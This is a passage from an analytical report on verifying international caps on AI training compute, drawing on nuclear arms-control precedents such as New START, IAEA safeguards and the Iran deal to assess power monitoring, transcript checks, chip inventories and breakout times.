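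The more serious weakness is the recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will treat training as permitted and later miss it without any sign of trouble. In the experiment, the hardest case was completely hidden when training made up only about 5% of the samples used to set the alarm level. Nuclear inspectors know this problem from proposals to verify warheads by comparing each one with a template, a warhead whose measurements serve as the standard, because someone first has to show that the template is a real warhead. In a data center, inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later run some known training to test whether the monitor still detects it.

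One meter on a site's main power line would be far simpler than 100,000 sensors. The synchronized steps of a large training run make its power draw rise and fall about once a second. A meter can detect this pattern, which isn't visible to a satellite. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate, and needed only two readings a second.

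Of the eight simulated disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked well. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows. A full day of monitoring still caught 87% of those runs, though longer monitoring would have caught few of the rest. In a small training experiment, this disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93%. A violator might accept that, but would need nearly twice the chips or nearly twice the time.

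These results come from simulated data centers, and detection may be harder in real ones. Operators already treat the power swings as an engineering problem. In the simulation, equipment that filtered out almost all of the rhythm cut detection by about half. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the detector. If a reinforcement learning run spends 70% of its time on rollouts, the once-a-second rhythm would be present for at most 30% of the run.

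### Shavit's scheme for checking a run after the fact

Classifying work as training is only the first step when some training is legal. To enforce a cap, inspectors also need to know how much compute went into a run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a way to establish this afterwards from records. (Chinchilla was a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme works as follows:

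1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It also logs a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that serves as a fingerprint, since nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same code.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals.
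3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the logged fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer must supply the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. Inspectors choose random segments of the transcript. They load the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeat the training on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
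6. If the transcript holds up, inspectors use it to calculate the run's compute and check any other rules.

The developer would not hand over its data or weights. Step 5 would run on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, and inspectors would learn only whether the checks succeeded.

Inspectors can check a sample of chips, because a large training run leaves traces on many of them. Shavit considers a world with 10 million advanced chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching such a run, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Doubling the number of chips in the world would roughly double the number of inspectors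 needed.

The chance of finding a forged transcript follows the same kind of formula as the chance that someone exposes a secret project. If a fraction q of the segments is false and inspectors re-run k segments chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Share of segments that are false | 10 segments checked | 100 checked | 1,000 checked | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
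|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the run, so a large run needs no more checks than a small one. The computing and storage needed depend on how finely the developer divides the transcript. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 100,000 segments of 10²¹ FLOP each. Re-running 299 of them takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.3% of the original run, which 1,000 H100s can perform in about nine days at 40% of peak speed. But a checkpoint for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 5 terabytes if it includes the optimizer's data, so storing one per segment would take 500 petabytes. With 10,000 longer segments, storage falls to 50 petabytes, but re-running 299 of them takes almost three months on the same chips.

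Training can be repeated, and this is the only respect in which AI is easier to verify than a nuclear test. An explosion destroys the device and changes the rock around it, so nobody can repeat it to settle a dispute about its yield, and seismologists have to work from whatever their instruments recorded at the time. Inspectors can rerun a recorded stretch of training months later, as often as they like, and can choose the stretch after the developer has handed in the record. If the record is accurate, the rerun will give nearly the same result. Tiny differences in how hardware carries out the arithmetic add up, so both sides have to agree beforehand on how large a difference to accept.

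All of this assumes that re-running a false segment exposes it. Researchers have constructed false transcripts that pass earlier versions of the test, and no one has yet proved any method secure. If a forgery passes half of the checks, inspectors need about twice as many, and if it passes all of them, more checks don't help. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, and that developers log a fingerprint of their data and settings before the run starts. A forger would then have to commit to a false record before knowing which weights the chips would log.

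The second defense doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run. Repeating the rollouts is also hard because, as Gholipour and colleagues report, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Developers already struggle with these mismatches in training, and inspectors would have to decide whether a mismatch had an innocent cause.

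The scheme also needs chips that can keep a trustworthy log. Many existing chips lack the security features for this, and a government with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat those features. Physical inspection is meant to catch such tampering, since most of these attacks leave damage.

### Accounting for work that nobody declared

An operator could hand over a perfect transcript of a legal run and fail to declare a second run on the same chips. Repeating segments of the first run would not reveal the second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and four co-authors, 2025) therefore separates checking that declared work is reported accurately from checking that no work has been left out. A violator will exploit whichever check is weaker, so a treaty needs both to be strong.

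Besides the three layers of verification that rely on people, the study describes three technical ones:

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip signs a certificate showing which code and data it used | The most complete view of the work | Much more secure chips, and perhaps replacement of existing ones |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record samples of the data that chips exchange | Operators could add them to existing chips | Devices that both sides trust, and methods to match the data with declared work |
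| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar sensors measure total activity, and trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work | Operators could add them to existing chips | Better tests for forgeries, accurate estimates of normal power use, and tamper-proof enclosures |

The first layer builds on features that some chips already have. The UK AI Security Institute used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Securing these features against a hostile government is much harder. In 2024, by Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in this kind of technology from Intel and AMD. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

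In the third layer, inspectors estimate from power readings how much computation a site performed, then subtract the declared work that they have verified. The remainder should be close to zero, but no estimate is exact. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year at 40% of peak speed. If the estimate can be off by 10%, an operator could hide a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within the margin of error, which would break a cap of 10²⁶. Larger sites require more precise estimates, so this method works worst at the biggest data centers unless other checks cover the gap.

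*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a device that would use network taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device would hash all data going in or out and send only the hashes to inspectors. Inspectors would later pick some of the hashes, and the operator would have to produce the original data in a secure facility. There, the declared model would have to give the same answers to the same prompts.

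Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters let the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors. The device also rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers the two sides generate together. It evens out the timing between packets as well. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

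The device is meant to stop the operator from getting a secretly trained model out of the cluster, but it does not prevent the training itself. If the operator secretly used the forbidden model to answer customers, its answers would not match those of the declared model. The scheme depends on guards who keep people from carrying out storage drives, and on replaying inference accurately enough to notice a substitution.

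It also depends on frequent sampling. With 3,200 random checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of the records are false. But 0.1% of a fully used 100-gigabit link is 12.5 megabytes a second, enough to send out Llama 3.1 405B's 810 gigabytes of weights in 18 hours. If inspectors spread their 3,200 checks over a month of traffic, they would probably miss the transfer, so they would have to sample every day.

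Most of these methods need somewhere to examine secret data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues build their plan around a data center that both governments have verified and that runs checks without revealing either side's secrets. Simple devices built only for verification would sit in ordinary data centers and supply the evidence. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including training spread over many small sites, rapid progress in algorithms, and military use of the same systems.

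Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a compute threshold set today would be 243 times too high by then.

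## Counting chips as treaties counted launchers

A hardware ceiling avoids much of this difficulty because inspectors need to know only how many chips a party has and where they are, not what the chips are computing. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited missiles and bombers in a similar way, and inspectors checked those limits on site from 2011 until the pandemic stopped their visits in 2020.

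### How New START kept its ceilings

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the limit of 800 was meant to make breakout harder. Without it, a party could have kept hundreds of empty launchers in reserve and loaded them once it decided to violate the treaty.

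Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier that the parties used in their notifications and that inspectors could check on site. Twice a year, each side declared its totals, including the number of warheads at every missile and submarine base. Between declarations, it reported weapons that moved or changed status. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* adds that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before any missile left the factory, so that American satellites could watch for it.

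Each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year, according to the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010). Ten were for bases with deployed weapons and eight for sites that had only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could check at most ten missiles a year, but the hosts didn't know which ones the inspectors would pick, so a false declaration at any base could be caught.

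After Russia stopped sending data in February 2023, the United States had to check compliance without Russian cooperation. The State Department was still highly confident that Russia did not go far above the treaty limits in 2024. But it could not rule out that Russia had slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads for part of the year, since satellites can't see the warheads inside a missile.

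Launchers suited this system unusually well. A Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, is about 18 meters long and weighs around 36 tonnes. Each side had only a few hundred missiles and bombers. Governments owned all of them and there was no civilian market for them, so a missile in an undeclared warehouse had no innocent explanation. AI chips are small, number in the millions and belong mostly to private companies, which buy, rent out and move them for ordinary business reasons.

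Washington and Moscow were also evenly matched. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements on how intensively they provide for verification. New START scored 56.84 out of 100, second only to START I. They credit political symmetry, since both sides had equal reason and ability to demand checks of each other. Chips are far less evenly divided. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An equal ceiling for both countries would either force the United States to give up most of its chips or let China expand several times over.

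### Defining the unit

The simplest ceiling would limit the number of chips, but it would not limit their total computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it supplies to Google, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. Under a ceiling of one million chips, a party could replace a million H100s with a million of these TPUs and have about 2.5 times the computing power.

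Missile treaties had a similar problem, because one missile can carry a single warhead and another ten. START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and used data from flight tests to check it. New START replaced most of these numbers with direct counts, though each bomber still counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Assigned numbers would suit chips better than they suited missiles, because all chips of one model have nearly the same capacity. Inspectors could test a few samples of each model to confirm its rating, then multiply that rating by the number of chips.

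The H100-equivalent is a rating of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy, and other number formats can give different ratios between chips. The rating also leaves out memory speed and the links between chips, which matter greatly for inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

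Chip designers would also design around whatever a treaty measured, as they already have with American export controls. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with those controls. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip generates text. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or around 1.5 million chips at 15% each. A ceiling on arithmetic speed alone would count them at a small fraction of their value for running AI services, so the definition should also cover memory bandwidth and the links between chips.

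### Taking a first inventory

Once negotiators have agreed on a unit, each party has to declare what it already owns. The best public starting point is the worldwide total of 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI. They describe this as a number of chips, but it is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

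The 15% of this stock that Epoch AI had located by then is probably a share of capacity, like the recent 46%, so the two can be compared. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 44% of the world's capacity at only 86 sites, so inspectors could check a large part of that capacity by visiting fewer than a hundred places.

Epoch AI has published newer growth rates but no newer world total in the same form. If the stock grew 2.6-fold during 2026, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of December.

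The ownership data for the 20.2 million break down as follows:

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other or unknown | 3.36 | 17% |

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the total, so a few declarations would cover most of it. The remaining owners are much harder to list. Epoch AI says they include dozens of smaller cloud companies, research laboratories, businesses that run their own models, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Most of these owners are probably not hiding anything, but the group is large enough to conceal a big cluster.

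Governments could count chips much better than outside researchers, because they can require Nvidia and other sellers to hand over customer lists, then check those lists against what buyers declare. Baker points out that detailed declarations help even when they are false. One inspection can expose a lie if a party lists the chips at each site, whereas disproving a national total takes knowledge of many sites.

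The parties would also have to agree whose ceiling each chip counts toward, a question New START avoided because each government operated its own launchers. An American company may own chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer, and most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to cloud companies. A rule based on ownership would let China rent capacity above its ceiling, and one based on location would let either side exceed its ceiling by building in third countries. Counting chips by user would be the most accurate, but a cloud chip's user can change from hour to hour.

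### Tracking new production

Chip production is a great help here because so few companies can do the hardest steps. Koopmanschap and Barten name the main ones:

- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory in one unit.
- SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need.
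- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

Inspectors could register chips at a few factories and follow them through testing and packaging to a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

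Baker describes how the checks at a factory might work. Instruments on the machines would record their output, auditors would look for undeclared purchases of materials, and guards would inspect outgoing shipments. Data centers would have to keep newly delivered chips for a minimum period, so that inspectors arriving at short notice could confirm the delivery. Nuclear plants already do this with some materials. Owners would destroy old chips in front of inspectors or store them until they were obsolete.

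New START's advance notice would add little to these checks. Each side used it to know when to look for a missile by satellite, but no one can recognize a truckload of chips in a satellite image. The checks would depend entirely on the records and the people at the gates.

A treaty between Washington and Beijing would also depend on companies in countries that are not parties to it. Sending inspectors to TSMC would raise the question of Taiwan's status, because China considers the island its own territory. The suppliers listed above matter less for chips made in China. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Chinese factories make Huawei's chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government has never let ASML sell there. Inspectors would need access to those factories, because controlling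 ASML's sales would not reveal how many chips the factories produce.

Epoch AI estimates that, despite export controls, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's stock, into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The controls were a weak test of whether chips can be tracked, since no global registry followed each chip and buyers in China broke no Chinese law by reselling them. Even so, the smuggling shows that private companies can move chips on this scale without much help from a government, which was never true of long-range missiles.

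### Checking the balance

Nuclear material accounting is a closer precedent for counting chips than the New START treaty is, because uranium, like chips, has lawful uses and moves between civilian owners. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the basic principle as comparing the amount a site should have according to its records with a measured physical inventory.

The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the formula:

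MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is everything that arrived, Y is everything that left, and PE is the physical inventory at the end.

Public reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, provides enough figures for a rough chip balance. The company started in 2023, so PB is zero. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. If no chips legitimately left, the calculation is:

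MUF = (0 + 136,000 − 0) − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

Epoch AI converts the missing chips to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Reporters suspect that the chips went to China, but nobody has proved it. Inspectors can conclude from the formula only that more than a third of the imports need an explanation.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in powder or liquid form. Plants that process uranium or plutonium in those forms normally have some material unaccounted for (MUF), because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment. Where operators handle separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the Department of Energy says MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Chips are also separate items, so complete and accurate records would match a count of them exactly.

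In January 2003, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Japan's Tokai plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than expected. An official attributed most of the gap to measurement and calculation errors. The gap was only about 3%, but it was enough plutonium for 25 bombs. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, adds that yearly gaps too small for one bomb can add up to more than a bomb's worth over several years. Large plants have long been a weakness of the safeguards system. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an older finding that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plants that handle plutonium in bulk.

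Small percentage errors are just as serious for chips. A 1% error in counting New START's 700 deployed missiles and bombers would be 7, which would hardly change the balance between two large arsenals. A 1% error in counting a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be 202,000, more than twelve times the cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1 and enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. For a stock of 50 million, it would be 500,000.

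Ordinary delays could produce an error of that size. Epoch AI notes that chips can take weeks or months to start operating after delivery, and that some go first to a company that assembles servers. If Google's TPUs spend an average of one month between shipment and operation, about 670,000 H100-equivalents would be in transit or storage at any moment at the shipping rate of late 2026. The registry would have to assign each of these chips to somebody.

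To find out whether many chips are missing, inspectors can pick identifiers at random from the registry and ask the owner to produce those chips. The formula for catching forged training transcripts applies here too, and Baker gives a version that yields the number of checks. In its simplest form, it is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip, M is the number missing and N is the number on the list. For a list of 20.2 million chips and a 90% chance:

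| Chips missing | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 202,000 (1%) | 230 |
| 10,000 | 4,650 |
| 1,000 | 46,500 |

These numbers are manageable. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 and verified 25,000 tamper-indicating seals a year.

However, the formula assumes that innocent mistakes never happen. Suppose clerks have lost track of one chip in a thousand, and a party has also stolen 10,000. With 4,650 checks, inspectors would expect to find about seven missing chips, compared with about five if there had been no theft, and chance alone could easily account for the difference. They would have to find out what happened to every missing chip, and the method only works if companies keep very accurate books. It also can't reveal chips that never entered the registry, so it depends on an honest first inventory and good control of production.

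### Limiting a stock that the public uses

Nuclear safeguards are a precedent for counting chips but a poor one for capping them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't limit how much uranium a state may use in power plants, as long as inspectors can account for it. New START did cap missiles, but a country that gave one up lost no electricity, medicine or commerce.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran comes closer, since it capped a civilian technology. It limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and, for ten years, to 5,060 working centrifuges at its main enrichment plant. The centrifuges had to be an early, slow model, so the cap would still limit enrichment capacity as Iran developed better ones. The agreement had strong verification, ranking fourth in the scoring by Wan and colleagues, but the United States withdrew in 2018. The limits cost Iranian consumers very little directly,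 because Russia supplied the fuel for the country's only nuclear power plant.

A chip ceiling would affect far more people. According to Epoch AI, the largest owners mainly rent their chips to other companies, use them to develop and run their own models, and use them to power products such as search and recommendations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top AI developers. A ceiling on the total stock would therefore restrict many companies that have never trained a frontier model.

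The shortage would come quickly, because services are already short of capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If the stock would otherwise grow 2.6-fold in a year, a one-year freeze would leave users with 38% of the capacity they would have had. Companies would have to raise prices or ration access. They could recover part of the loss by replacing old chips with new ones that run AI agents better at the same H100 rating, but only if the treaty's definition ignored memory speed, and that omission would weaken the ceiling.

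Growth also makes it hard to choose a ceiling. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If negotiators set a ceiling at the present stock and needed two years to bring it into force, the stock would be 6.8 times as large by then at 2.6-fold yearly growth, and owners would have to give up 85% of their chips to comply. The limit on strategic launchers and bombers fell by half between START I and New START, and the two governments had more than two decades to make that cut.

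Negotiators could avoid such a cut by setting the ceiling well above the current stock or letting it rise every year. That would protect ordinary services but leave each party with enough chips for very large training runs.

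## Calculating how fast an inference fleet could turn to training

With a ceiling that high, a party could break an event cap by switching lawful chips from serving customers to training, without hiding or smuggling any. Nuclear negotiators measure this kind of danger by breakout time, which is how long a party would take, once it decides to violate an agreement, to complete the forbidden activity with assets it may lawfully hold.

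### Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal

In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, breakout meant producing enough material for one bomb. The basic calculation is a division:

breakout time = material still needed / rate of production

In a statement republished by the United States Institute of Peace, the US government said the deal had lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Iran dismantled two thirds of its centrifuges, which slowed production, and shipped out 98% of its enriched uranium, a stockpile that would have given it a head start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the deal's limits were meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years, counting only Iran's declared facilities. Breakout time would then have started to shrink as limits expired from January 2026.

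The arrangement broke down much earlier. The Congressional Research Service reports that Iran was exceeding some limits by July 2019 and stopped allowing the deal's special monitoring in February 2021.

Breakout time covers only part of the time needed to make a weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, which explains the calculation, Iran would still have had to design and build the bomb. That would have given other governments more time to react. By contrast, a developer that completes a forbidden training run already has a working model.

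A long breakout time helps only if inspectors notice the violation early. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives estimates of how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. They range from 7–10 days for material already in metal form to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match this conversion time. Inspections therefore have to be frequent enough to catch a diversion before the state can finish the conversion.

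The agency has trouble following its own rule. Its shortest standard interval is one month, at least three times the conversion time for metal. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals everywhere, and finds little evidence that it has ever prevented a diversion in time.

### The formula for AI

For a training run, the calculation becomes:

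T = setup time + C / (N × p × u)

T is the breakout time, C is the compute of the forbidden run in FLOP, N is the number of chips diverted, and p is each chip's peak speed. Utilization, u, is the share of that speed that goes into useful training work. The table uses p = 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, and leaves out setup time.

| Chips diverted | Utilization | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
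|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 700,000 | 0.4 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 4.1 days |

A utilization of 0.4 is typical of a cluster built for training. The 0.1 figure is an assumption for chips networked for inference, which would spend most of their time waiting for data from each other during training. The last row is the size of the largest data center Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A site of 700,000 H100-equivalents could repeat that run in three weeks.

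These times also show why a treaty should define a large run by its compute rather than its duration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets its scope at thousands of chips working for multiple months. At a utilization of 0.4, 5,000 chips perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, and 100,000 chips do the same in four and a half days.

### How often inspectors would have to come

If inspectors came once a month on a known date, a party with 100,000 well-connected chips could start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP after one visit and finish just before the next. With visits every three months, it could complete three such runs between them.

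Unannounced visits are better. If they come at random moments, on average once every I days, the chance that at least one falls within a run of T days is:

P = 1 − e^(−T/I)

If inspectors visit once a month on average, they have a 98% chance of arriving during a 116-day run, 62% for a 29-day run, 9% for a 2.9-day run and 1% for a 7-hour run. They also have to recognize what the chips are doing.

Governments need time to respond as well. If they take two weeks to confirm a finding and act on it, a visit helps only in the first 15 days of a 29-day run, and the chance of a visit in that period falls to 39%. Raising the chance to 90% would require visits every six or seven days on average, at every site large enough to matter. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the same chips would end before governments could respond, so no schedule of visits would work.

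Periodic inspections can therefore enforce a cap only if breakout takes several months. If breakout is faster, a treaty needs continuous monitoring of the chips and a response the parties have agreed in advance, such as cutting the power to a site.

How much risk to accept is a political choice. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

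### What the formula leaves out

Setup time is the hardest term to estimate. A company that both trains and serves models already has the engineers, software and data, and may be able to move chips from serving to training within days. A cloud provider that has only served other companies' models would have to recruit a team and assemble trillions of tokens of text. If the chips lack a fast network, buying and installing switches and cables for 100,000 of them could take months.

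Equipment failures lower u. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips, although the run made progress more than 90% of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. A team doing this for the first time, in a hurry and perhaps in secret, would probably lose more time than Meta did.

The shortest times in the table are also too short because training steps have to run one after another. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has 100,000 steps, finishing in seven hours leaves a quarter of a second per step. 100,000 chips can hardly divide and combine their work that fast, so at some point extra chips stop helping. On the other hand, developers can train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its V3 model, and an H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as the formula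 assumes.

Customers would notice a large diversion. A company that took half its chips off a popular service would have to slow it down, raise prices or turn users away, and foreign governments could see that without inspectors. A company that took only a tenth might hide the change by using spare capacity, such as chips that normally sit idle at night.

Some training needs hardly any conversion of an inference fleet. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord distinguishes inference that serves outside users from inference that feeds training within the laboratory. Reinforcement learning uses the second kind. The fleet can generate the model's attempts at tasks on its existing network while a smaller cluster updates the weights.

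### The head start from an existing model

A violator does not have to begin with random weights. If it continues training a model that has already used C₀ FLOP, the formula becomes:

T = setup time + (C − C₀) / (N × p × u)

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute and a party has a lawful model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 100,000 chips at a utilization of 0.4, the party could cross the cap after 2.9 days of further training, compared with 29 days if it started from scratch.

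That is less alarming than it looks, because a model just above the cap is hardly more capable than one just below it. Negotiators should measure breakout time to the level of compute they fear. If they fear models of 10²⁷ FLOP and set the cap at 10²⁶, a party that already has a lawful model at the cap would need another 263 days, compared with 289 from scratch. A wide gap between the cap and the feared level therefore removes most of the head start that a lawful model gives, but in this example it also limits lawful developers to a tenth of the feared level.

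Post-training can undo this protection. Reasoning training was estimated to be worth up to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If a party could get a gain of that size from 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, it could turn a lawful 10²⁶ FLOP model into the equivalent of a 10²⁷ FLOP model in about three days of computing, though designing the tasks and graders would take longer. No formula based on FLOP alone can capture this, so negotiators would have to judge from experience how much capability a few days of post-training can add, and they should expect the answer to change.

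Iran's uranium stock posed a similar problem, which the nuclear deal addressed by requiring Iran to ship the stock abroad. A party could not give up its model weights in the same way, because it could keep a copy.

### How growth shortens the time

Even if every party obeys the treaty, breakout time shrinks as the lawful fleet grows. For pretraining, the relevant figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026 is the 2.6-fold yearly growth in raw computing power, because N × p measures raw computing power. If a party can always divert the same share of its fleet, a 29-day breakout falls to 11 days after one year of growth at that rate and to 4.3 days after two.

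Reinforcement learning generates its attempts through inference, so the relevant figure is the 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity to run AI agents. At that rate, generation that takes 29 days would take just over 6 days a year later.

Better algorithms shorten the time further by lowering C for the same capability. If they cut C to a third each year, the 29 days fall to 3.7 after one year. The Iran deal kept breakout time from shrinking this way by holding enrichment capacity nearly constant for a decade. An AI treaty that lets commercial fleets grow has to lengthen breakout time in some other way.

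Five methods are available, and each should be judged by how quickly the owner could undo it. A software setting that an engineer can change in an hour adds an hour to the setup time, while missing cables or chip circuits can add months.

### Chips built only for inference

If part of the fleet could run models but not train them, those chips would not count toward N. Designers have some room to make such chips. Training has to store intermediate results for the backward pass and extra data for the optimizer, so a chip with little memory or a fixed order of operations is poor at it.

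The inference chips now on sale are a weak guarantee against training, though. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list products from Groq, Amazon and Etched, and note that a method for training on Amazon's Inferentia has already been published. They think some existing designs may be limited enough, and that suitable chips would take one to four years to develop. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to avoid such limits. Google introduced its Ironwood chip for inference in April 2025, and by that November it was also promoting the chip for large-scale training.

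Lawful users would lose flexibility. Companies now shift chips between research and serving customers as demand changes, and a chip restricted enough to reassure an inspector might not run next year's type of model.

The change would also come slowly. If every new chip were inference-only and the fleet grew 2.6-fold in a year, 62% of its computing power would be inference-only by the end of that year. Breakout time would stop shrinking at once, but it would still be 29 days because all the old chips could train. It would lengthen only as those chips wore out. The main objection to relying on inference-only chips is that they could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

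### Limits on the links between chips

Training needs far more traffic across a cluster than inference does, so a treaty could divide a data center into pods that each have fast internal links but only a very slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of about 128 chips. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on bandwidth or latency.

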